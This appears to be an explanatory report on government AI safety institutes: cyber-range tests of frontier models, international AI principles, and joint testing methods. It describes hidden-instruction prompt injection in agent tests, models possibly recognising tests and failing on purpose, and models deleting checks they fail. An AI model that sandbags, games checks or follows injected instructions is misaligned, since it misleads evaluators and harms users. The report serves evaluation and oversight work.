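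The Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only applying known techniques. AISI called this "original and experimental security research." A company that has fixed every weakness it knows of may therefore still have others that a model could find.

### What the result supports

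AISI concluded that the runs support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's safety framework. One criterion for that tier is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish.

AISI misconfigured the range, which weakens part of that conclusion. The models started with more access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they were in a similar position to an attacker who already has a foothold in the company. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can compromise a hardened network from such a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

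Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to watch for and respond to intruders. The runs therefore do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage in a company that was defending itself. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so a model had fewer ways in but also less of a network to navigate. The results also do not apply to the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on.

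AISI asked readers to treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' skill, since better prompts or more time could only have revealed more of it, but less reliable for the danger to a real company, where safeguards and active defenders would both make an attack harder. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out two months later.

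### From findings to release

The NCSC published its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as AISI's results, so it had evidently seen them beforehand. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarised the NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing security patches within hours. The NCSC did not need OpenAI's consent to give this advice, which is useful whichever company's model an attacker uses. The public, however, learned of AISI's results two weeks after the model's release.

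OpenAI decided for itself how to release the model. It told the *Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version, and that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for users seeking broader access. A more permissive version is meant only for approved security users, whom OpenAI also monitors. AISI's findings may have influenced these decisions, but OpenAI had reached its "Critical" rating by the day of release and might have taken the same precautions anyway.

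The effect of SecureBio's test of the same model is easier to trace. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had already been refusing them, so the change restored a second layer of protection behind one that was working.

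The timing probably helped. OpenAI had 18 days between SecureBio's preliminary findings and the release, but only four after AISI's November tests ended. In four days, a company can still tighten its filters or restrict who gets the model, but retraining and retesting it would be much harder.

### Tests that compare countries

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They wanted to know how far Kimi K3 was behind the best American models, and whether it was ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model so far.

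Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code, it scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the range in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

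UK AISI and CAISI also placed models on a common scale, on which a model 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower model solves a task half the time, the higher one would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than those of other models because the testers estimated it from ExploitBench alone. The model's hosting arrangements had limited them to some of their usual tests.

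The American centre had earlier evaluated another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. The centre tested the model on software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber capability. NIST reported that it was the most capable model from any Chinese developer at its release, but that it lagged behind the leading American models and was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A mathematics score is more useful for measuring the American lead than for judging whether a model is dangerous, and US CAISI's 2025 task list includes such comparisons with "adversary" systems.

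The purpose of a test affects how much an error matters. If AISI overrates a model's hacking ability, companies may spend money on defences before they need them. An error in a comparison between countries could mislead officials deciding on export controls or how fast to build.

### Where voluntary testing can fail

Zero Energy has so far produced results for only one company's models. AISI expects to test other developers' models, but until it does, nobody knows whether Anthropic's or Google's would do as well. Companies have an incentive to refuse testing, because a company that refuses, as Anthropic did in September, avoids the alarming headlines that followed cooperation. OpenAI's willingness to hand over a model without its cyber safeguards supports the British ministers' case for cooperation, but it doesn't help AISI test the models of a company that refuses.

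Testers also have limited time, which becomes a bigger problem as the tests get harder. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, so a single copy of the model could complete about two runs in a four-day window. Testers can run many copies at once if they have the computing power, but they don't have time to study the first results and then design a better test. A model that fails in such a window may only have needed longer, as AISI acknowledged for GPT-5.6 Sol.

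Models may also recognise that they are being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, recorded more signs of this than with earlier models. A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose to hide an ability. That cannot explain a score of twelve out of twelve, but it could make a future failure misleading. A model might also attack a network it thinks is simulated but leave a real one alone, so the runs are evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, not of what it would choose to do.

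AISI has mainly responded to doubts about its methods by publishing their limits alongside the results and changing the next test. This works well for setup errors but less well when models recognize that they are being tested, because a more realistic test network is slow to build and future models may recognize it too. Members of the Network are also trying to agree on common practices for running evaluations.

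Finally, the findings are not binding in Britain or the United States. Even after a result this serious, OpenAI had no duty to delay its launch, whereas the EU's AI Office could have ordered changes if the model had broken the rules of the AI Act. The British government has never treated this as a defect. Its founding paper for the institute left release decisions to others, and by that standard AISI did its job once ministers, the NCSC and the company knew what the model could do. This is reasonable as long as one of them can and will act, but in this case only the company could have delayed the release.

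### The White House accord

Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and describes the commitments as voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) counts four layers of oversight, including external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

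The accord is voluntary, so it did not legally require any company to give the American centre a model. Outside audits could still be useful, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which an institute with access only to the model cannot do. But a company could pass such an audit and still release a model whose abilities nobody outside the company had measured.

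The US government had a separate framework for testing frontier models, also voluntary. It finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check what the companies had agreed to or whether they were doing it. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the White House on 29 September, Robles reported.

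In Britain, access continued on the old terms. AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks after the companies signed the accord and a week before the public could use the model.

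## International principles on AI and what they ask of institutes

Since 2019, governments have agreed on a series of international texts about AI, almost all without legal force. Some contain value principles, which state how AI should treat people, for example fairly, transparently and with respect for human rights. Others contain severe-risk commitments, which are promises to find and limit the worst dangers of advanced models, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. The two lead an institute to different work. To test for fairness, it might check whether a hiring system rejects more applicants of one caste than another, whereas testers who start from severe risks build something like Zero Energy, the simulated network that OpenAI's models attacked in the British tests.

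| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | May 2019, revised 2023 and 2024 | 47 adherents by 2024, including the EU | Values | Political commitment |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | 193 member states | Values | Political commitment |
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments, for companies to follow | Mostly severe risks | Voluntary |
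| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Both | Political commitment |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Safety research and institutes | Political commitment |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Values and access to AI | Political commitment |
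| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, on the first list | Access to AI and development | Voluntary |

### The OECD and UNESCO on values

The OECD, whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first set of AI principles agreed between governments on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five of them:

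- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, infrastructure, policy, skills and international cooperation. An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adhering countries to do their best to carry it out. In June 2019, the leaders of the G20, which includes India and China, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD text.

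The OECD has revised its AI Principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system to clearly cover generative AI. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, misuse and the environment, and one on ensuring that people can override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. That last addition would also fit in an agreement on frontier models, so texts on values and texts on severe risks differ in emphasis. After the second revision, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the EU.

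In 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It reached many more countries than the OECD text and is also non-binding. It covers much of the same ground at greater length, with more on culture, gender and the environment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that many researchers find efforts like these insufficient because so many rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The main exception on its list is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it.

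### Hiroshima, Bletchley and Seoul on severe risks

The G7 governments wrote the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023 for companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, companies should test their systems for serious dangers before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and protect them against theft.

A few days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They described human rights, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy as critically important issues that need to be addressed. They also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. But the joint agenda at the end of the declaration is entirely about frontier AI. It includes evaluation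 metrics, "tools for safety testing" and more expertise in government.

According to *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023), on the summit's second day the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss working together on tests. The same ten countries and the EU met again at the leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024. China and India had signed the Bletchley Declaration but were not part of this smaller group.

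In the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders supported efforts to "create or expand AI safety institutes" and similar bodies. An annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), lists what such bodies could do together: share information about what models can do, monitor incidents, exchange or jointly build evaluations and data sets, and set up common technical resources. It is the most demanding text in the table for the institutes, but the leaders wrote only that their steps "may include" these things, so the commitment would be hard to breach. The institutes have since worked out some shared evaluation practices through the Network.

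### Which institutes work from which texts

The British and American bodies work mainly on severe risks, and neither has had bias or fairness among its priorities since 2025.

In Britain, other bodies already dealt with value principles. The government has its own list, which covers safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and contestability, and leaves existing regulators to apply it in their sectors. A new institute with access to state secrets could add more on weapons and hacking than on biased lending, which a financial regulator can already investigate. In the United States, politics probably mattered more. The Trump administration was hostile to anything it could describe as censorship, but when it rewrote the centre's tasks, it kept tests for weapons risks because they serve national security.

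India's institute is supposed to work on both fairness and severe risks. The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written for the electronics ministry by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), would make it the main body for guiding "the safe and trusted development and use of AI in India". Its suggested functions include promoting tools for "bias mitigation, fairness testing, and explainability" and representing India in the Network, so that the country's views on "scale, diversity and inclusion" are heard. The committee also listed loss of control over AI and threats to national security among the main risks, so severe risks are within the institute's remit.

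This breadth follows from the Indian government's general policy of governing applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Most people in India will encounter AI through a voice assistant, a loan decision or a diagnosis, often in a language that the model's developers hardly tested. The most likely harms are therefore discrimination and exclusion, which a foreign institute's cyber tests would not find.

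Singapore had tools for applying value principles before it had an institute. Ravindran and colleagues cite two testing methods developed there, Veritas and AI Verify, which organisations can use to "evaluate fairness and transparency in real use cases". Singapore, unlike India, also took part in the testing session at Bletchley and the leaders' session in Seoul. Singapore therefore has a stake in both kinds of text, though the government's fairness tools do not depend on the institute.

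### How a text without legal force reaches an institute

A summit promise can lead a government to create an institute, and may help a minister win a budget for it, but some governments have announced institutes without such a promise or long after making one. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, noted that Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore had all established institutes, and the EU its AI Office, in the months after Bletchley, so the Seoul leaders were partly endorsing what some of them had already done. Australia made the same promise but took a year and a half to announce an institute. India, which was not in the leaders' session, announced one sooner.

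Standards are a slower way to put international principles into practice. The OECD recommends that governments promote global technical standards for trustworthy AI, and the Seoul leaders expressed the same intention. In India, the safety institute would draft standards, metrics and testing methods, and the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, would develop formal standards. Regulators could later make some voluntary measures compulsory. A bank might then have to meet a fairness requirement that began in an international declaration, although each step depends on an agency choosing to take it.

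Reporting schemes reach companies more directly. The OECD runs one for the Hiroshima code. Developers answer questions about how they manage risks and publish their answers. An institute can compare these answers with the results of its own tests.

India plans a national database of AI incidents, and what it records will depend on how it defines an incident. In the body of the guidelines, Ravindran and colleagues use the OECD's definition, an event in which an AI system leads to harm, but their glossary also includes malfunctions that could "potentially" cause harm. If a hospital's system recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse notices in time, only the glossary's definition would count this as an incident. The institute is meant to help turn incident reports into risk frameworks, so someone has to choose between the definitions before the database opens.

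### India's seven principles beside the OECD's five

A government can also restate international principles in a national guideline and have its institute support them. India did this in November 2025 with seven principles that it calls sutras. The drafting committee adapted them for the whole economy from an August report for the financial sector by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. India is not a member of the OECD, but the guideline's glossary uses the OECD's revised definition of artificial intelligence word for word.

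| India's principle | Nearest OECD principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trust is the Foundation | None; trustworthiness is the aim of the whole text | India treats trust as a condition for wide adoption |
| People First | Human rights and democratic values | India asks for human control but does not mention rights |
| Innovation over Restraint | None; support for innovation appears in the advice to governments | India makes it a principle and ranks it above caution |
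| Fairness and Equity | Fairness; inclusive growth | Very close; India names marginalised communities |
| Accountability | Accountability | The OECD adds that data and decisions must be traceable |
| Understandable by Design | Transparency and explainability | The OECD adds information that lets people challenge a result |
| Safety, Resilience and Sustainability | Robustness, security and safety; the environment comes under inclusive growth | India adds early warnings and smaller models; the OECD adds the ability to override or shut down a system |

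The largest difference is the principle of Innovation over Restraint. The committee wrote that, all other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". This tie-breaking rule could give a testing body more influence than its name suggests. The rule doesn't apply if an institute shows that a system makes serious errors for speakers of one language, because other things are then no longer equal. Without testing, officials may wrongly assume that they are. The principle is therefore safest in a country with an active institute, and India's has been slow to start.

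The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, responded to the concern that the guidelines are too permissive by stating that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" and that sector regulators remain responsible for enforcement. It also described the guidelines as principle-based, not prescriptive. A regulator that wants to stop a risky system must therefore use powers it has under existing law.

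The seven principles also leave out things the OECD names, including privacy, labour rights and democratic values. India's data protection act covers some of this, and the committee discusses privacy at length elsewhere in the guidelines. But an institute that based its tests only on the seven principles could check that a system treats groups equally and still miss that it leaks personal records.

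Small changes in wording can also matter. The committee wrote that humans should, as far as possible, have "final control" over AI systems. The official summary, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), says "meaningful control" instead. Final control means that a person can always have the last word, and a tester can check this by trying to overrule the system. People can disagree about what counts as meaningful control, and measuring it takes several more steps.

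The guidelines give the institute one important task that its original mandate lacked. The committee wants it to "test and evaluate AI systems for risks" and asks the government to provide adequate resources. The committee described the institute as "recently established", but three months later the official summary listed it among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend setting up.

### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi

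The hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 turned the discussion towards access to AI, openness, jobs and energy. The signatories of the final statement, who include China and India, want AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They briefly praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits but do not mention the institutes.

Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with national security. Downing Street denied it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed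 with. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement could be a defence of the Bletchley agenda. This has some merit, since the statement does not mention national security and the government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in the same month.

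The American government gave no official reasons for not signing the summit's statement, as the Law Gazette noted. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relayed reports that the government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (quoted in Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*). The British government, by contrast, objected that the statement did too little on security.

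A year later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summit as the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South. The Government of India's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers. Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, later gave the number as 91 in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The endorsers include Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and a text that all four can accept is unlikely to constrain any of them.

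The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited India with widening the debate from frontier risks to development, though the Paris signatories had already widened it considerably. In New Delhi, governments mostly took note of voluntary charters, guides and platforms for spreading AI more widely. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "human rights". On security, the endorsers recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt, is the part most useful to institutes.

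The United States could easily accept the New Delhi declaration because it respects national sovereignty, relies on industry, and drops the Paris language on human rights and gender equality. Britain's signature is harder to explain. The New Delhi text is no clearer than the Paris one on global governance and does not address national security either, so the reasons Britain gave for refusing to sign in Paris in 2025 do not fully explain why it signed in New Delhi. British ministers may have cared more about relations with India, or seen little risk in signing such a mild text once the United States had agreed to it.

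### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. UN members had agreed to hold it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the Paris signatories repeated the commitment. The dialogue is open to every UN member, whereas only ten countries and the EU took part in the leaders' session at Seoul. The dialogue gives governments without an institute, or without an invitation to the smaller meetings, a regular place to raise their concerns.

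India used the occasion to argue that developing countries must close large gaps in capacity before they can take a real part in governing AI. In the speech, which IANS reported in *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026), junior foreign minister Kirti Vardhan Singh named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of responsible governance, and said the New Delhi summit had reflected these principles. The summit's declaration does not mention human rights, so the speech was closer to the OECD's list than to the text India had negotiated five months earlier.

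The dialogue cannot decide anything for an institute or make a company hand over a model, although Singh called it "not merely a forum but a deciding forum". It is more likely to help the institutes by creating demand for testing. If dozens of governments ask for help with it, the few institutes that know how to do it will have a reason to share their methods.

### Proposals for a binding treaty

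Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give AI safety institutes much more authority. It would apply to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

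The threshold is the number of computing operations used in training, which is easier to measure than danger. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start regulating at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Any fixed number also goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Some of the proposals therefore include a review at least once a year.

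A harder problem is that the institutes' tests may not support such decisions. The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues accept this. Auditing a company's security and management as well as its model would help, because a careful company is less dangerous even when the tests are imperfect. But companies might tell less to an institute that could pause their work. A treaty would also achieve little without the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based.

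## How the institutes agree on shared testing methods

Two institutes can give the same model the same questions and get different scores, which makes it hard for one government to rely on another's results. The Network exists mainly to find out why this happens and to agree on voluntary guidance for testing methods that make results comparable.

### Ten members, without India

The Network, agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety" from the Network's name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the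 science of measurement.

India is not a member of the Network, although under its own guidelines the Indian institute is meant to represent the country there. The Network's announcements list its members but give no reason for other countries' absence. Timing may be part of the reason in India's case, because it announced its institute about ten weeks after the Network's first meeting. India and Kenya were both absent from the leaders' session in Seoul, yet Kenya joined, so that absence alone does not explain why India is not a member. The slow start of India's institute may matter more now, because members need people who can translate, run and grade tests.

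The Network planned to meet at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published shortly before the summit, members said they would compare lessons, try their methods on real uses of AI, and agree on priorities. Neither the Network's later guidance nor UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the next meeting, held in Seoul in July, reports a decision from New Delhi.

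### Why three institutes got different scores

Members ran three joint tests in the Network's first year, mostly on models that anyone could download. They wanted to improve their methods rather than judge the models, which are now old.

| Published | Led by | Models | Subject | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | 14, in the multilingual part |
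| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards, cyber skills | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, United Kingdom | Four, unnamed | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cyber skills | 9, in the part on fraud and leaks |

In the first test, the three institutes gave Llama 3.1 the same school mathematics problems, each with eight worked examples. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in the British test and 96.4 in the American test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on how much the model could write, and their software picked out its final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

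On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the British institute gave the model an F1 score of 73.3, Singapore's gave it 77.5 and the American institute gave it 82.7. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's output that is correct and R is the share of the correct answer that it gives. None of the institutes had made a mistake, but they had prompted the model differently. The American institute had asked it to reason step by step and had spent more time improving the instructions, while the British institute had used basic instructions and no examples. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do with effort. A minister who compared a British score for one model with an American score for another could easily mistake a difference in prompts for a difference between models.

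### What translation does to a test

The American testers also found that Llama 3.1 did much better in English than in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But they gave the model worked examples only in English, which may explain part of the gap.

The second exercise tested differences between languages more carefully. Institutes translated almost 700 prompts covering privacy, copyright, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were acceptable. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports average acceptability rates of 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. Rates were usually somewhat lower in other languages than in English, though within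 about 10 to 15 per cent. Attempts to trick the models drew the fewest acceptable answers, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the rate was lower in English than in other languages.

Even a correctly translated question can fail to test what it was meant to test. Canadian testers checked the Cantonese version for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped to copy it would have done nothing wrong. Rewriting such prompts for each country makes them more relevant but harder to compare with the English originals. The institutes can reduce this problem by choosing questions that suit many countries, but they probably can't remove it.

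Institutes often use another language model to grade answers automatically, because human reviewers are slow and expensive. In this exercise, the automatic judge's ratings differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The judge often passed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The answer covered the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge passed it, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

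The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) also covers cybersecurity, for which Japan and South Korea translated hacking exercises. This time the members agreed on prompts before starting, which shortened the review afterwards.

### Agents are harder to test

The Network published its third exercise when members met in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send private data or money to a stranger. Other tasks were harmless but easy to handle badly, such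 as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger model passed 46 per cent of these tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, a model reached about 99 per cent in the best category.

An agent also failed a task if it refused an innocent request or, in some cases, if it couldn't use the tools, so these figures don't show that most failures were harmful. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks went wrong during execution. A more capable agent could therefore pass more tasks without being any more careful, or do more damage on the criminal tasks because it would complete more of them.

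The sample was also small. With 156 tasks in each language, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The larger model's pass rates ranged from about 33 to 57 per cent across languages. That range is too wide for chance alone, but translation errors and differences between reviewers may account for part of it.

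Translating tests for agents is harder than for chatbots, because the tools need translating too. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the program the agent uses to look people up, the search fails. The testers had to decide which parts of the code a programmer in each country would write in the local language. Some simulated tools also behaved differently from real ones, and a few agents showed signs of detecting the simulation.

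The automatic judges did worse than before. One disagreed with people on about 23 per cent of tasks and the other on 28 per cent, and both were usually too lenient. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages, so other countries' institutes have found a problem that matters greatly to India, although no Indian institute took part.

In the cybersecurity part, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings of two open models. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the amount of text a model could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) produced almost no extra successes, but warns that stronger models may make better use of the higher limit. The models also ran into software bugs in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may be too low.

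Two members have since continued this work. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine tasks, when nobody is attacking them.

### What members agree on

After San Diego, the Network listed eight points of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they build or run it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
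- They should choose between testing a model at its best and testing it as people will use it, and set it up accordingly.
- They should check quality during design and again in the results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Results should come with estimates of uncertainty and should hold outside the test.
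- Evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures.

Most of the eight points are standard scientific practice, but the joint tests had shown how easily competent teams depart from it. The third point addresses the disagreement over the reading test, and the last reflects the work on translation. None sets a pass mark, so members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking skill and still disagree about how much is acceptable.

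They also left five questions open. The first is whether every test needs a risk model, meaning an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The others are what evaluators should do first when money is short, how much they should publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how best to test a whole AI system, such as a bank's chatbot with its filters and databases, rather than the model inside it.

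### The July 2026 guide, step by step

*Best Practice*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, expands some of these points into instructions for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and assumes the evaluator will use existing tests.

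An evaluator starts by defining the objective of the test. A company choosing between two models needs a different test from a government worried about cyber-attacks. How the evaluator should score a hiring tool depends on whether the employer cares more about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through.

The evaluator should next define the measurement construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. The guide's example is a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions. The definition should be precise and say what it leaves out, and each skill should be measured separately. If the questions are long and badly written, for instance, a low score may reflect weak reading rather than weak science skills.

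The evaluator then chooses a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions. It must be hard enough to show differences between the models, but not so hard that they all fail. A model may have seen the answers in training, so private questions are safer. Human scores on the same questions help readers judge whether a score of 10 per cent is poor or impressive.

The protocol sets out how the evaluator will ask the questions and grade the answers. Every model should always be graded the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may not show what another can do. If a language model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its decisions. The evaluator also has to weigh realism and thoroughness against cost.

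Evaluators eliciting a model's capabilities can be tempted to keep adjusting the prompts and settings until the score looks good. The guide therefore divides the questions into three groups. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 148 to improve the prompts, and the last 48 only for the final score. The Network says that reporting results on the questions used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

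This protection makes scores less precise. On 48 questions, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, too much to separate two similar models. The guide describes its proportions as a rule of thumb, less important than the number of questions in each group. An evaluator with a small benchmark may have to tune less or find more questions.

Before the full run, the evaluator should try the test on a few questions to catch errors. Running each question several times shows how much the answers vary. The evaluator should keep complete logs and record the model's version, the settings and the company that hosts the model, because the same model can perform differently on different hosts. Free software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handles much of this.

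Evaluators continue debugging throughout testing. A model may find the answers online or delete a check that it is failing, so evaluators should read transcripts as well as total scores. They should also look for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested, though it can do so without mentioning it. A score far from the developer's own figure may be due to a hosting fault.

### What the guide leaves out

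The guide does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes:

- red teaming and other tests of safeguards;
- agents;
- expert assessment of specialised skills;
- propensities, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- uplift studies;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging field.

The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats most of these limits in its summary for Australian readers.

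This list includes many of the tests that governments care about most. The British test of hacking on the Zero Energy network used agents, and SecureBio's work on refusals tested safeguards. A check on whether a hiring model favours one caste would probably count as a propensity test. India would also have to build many of its own tests, because existing ones rarely cover its languages and social groups. The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. Members plan to work on agents next.

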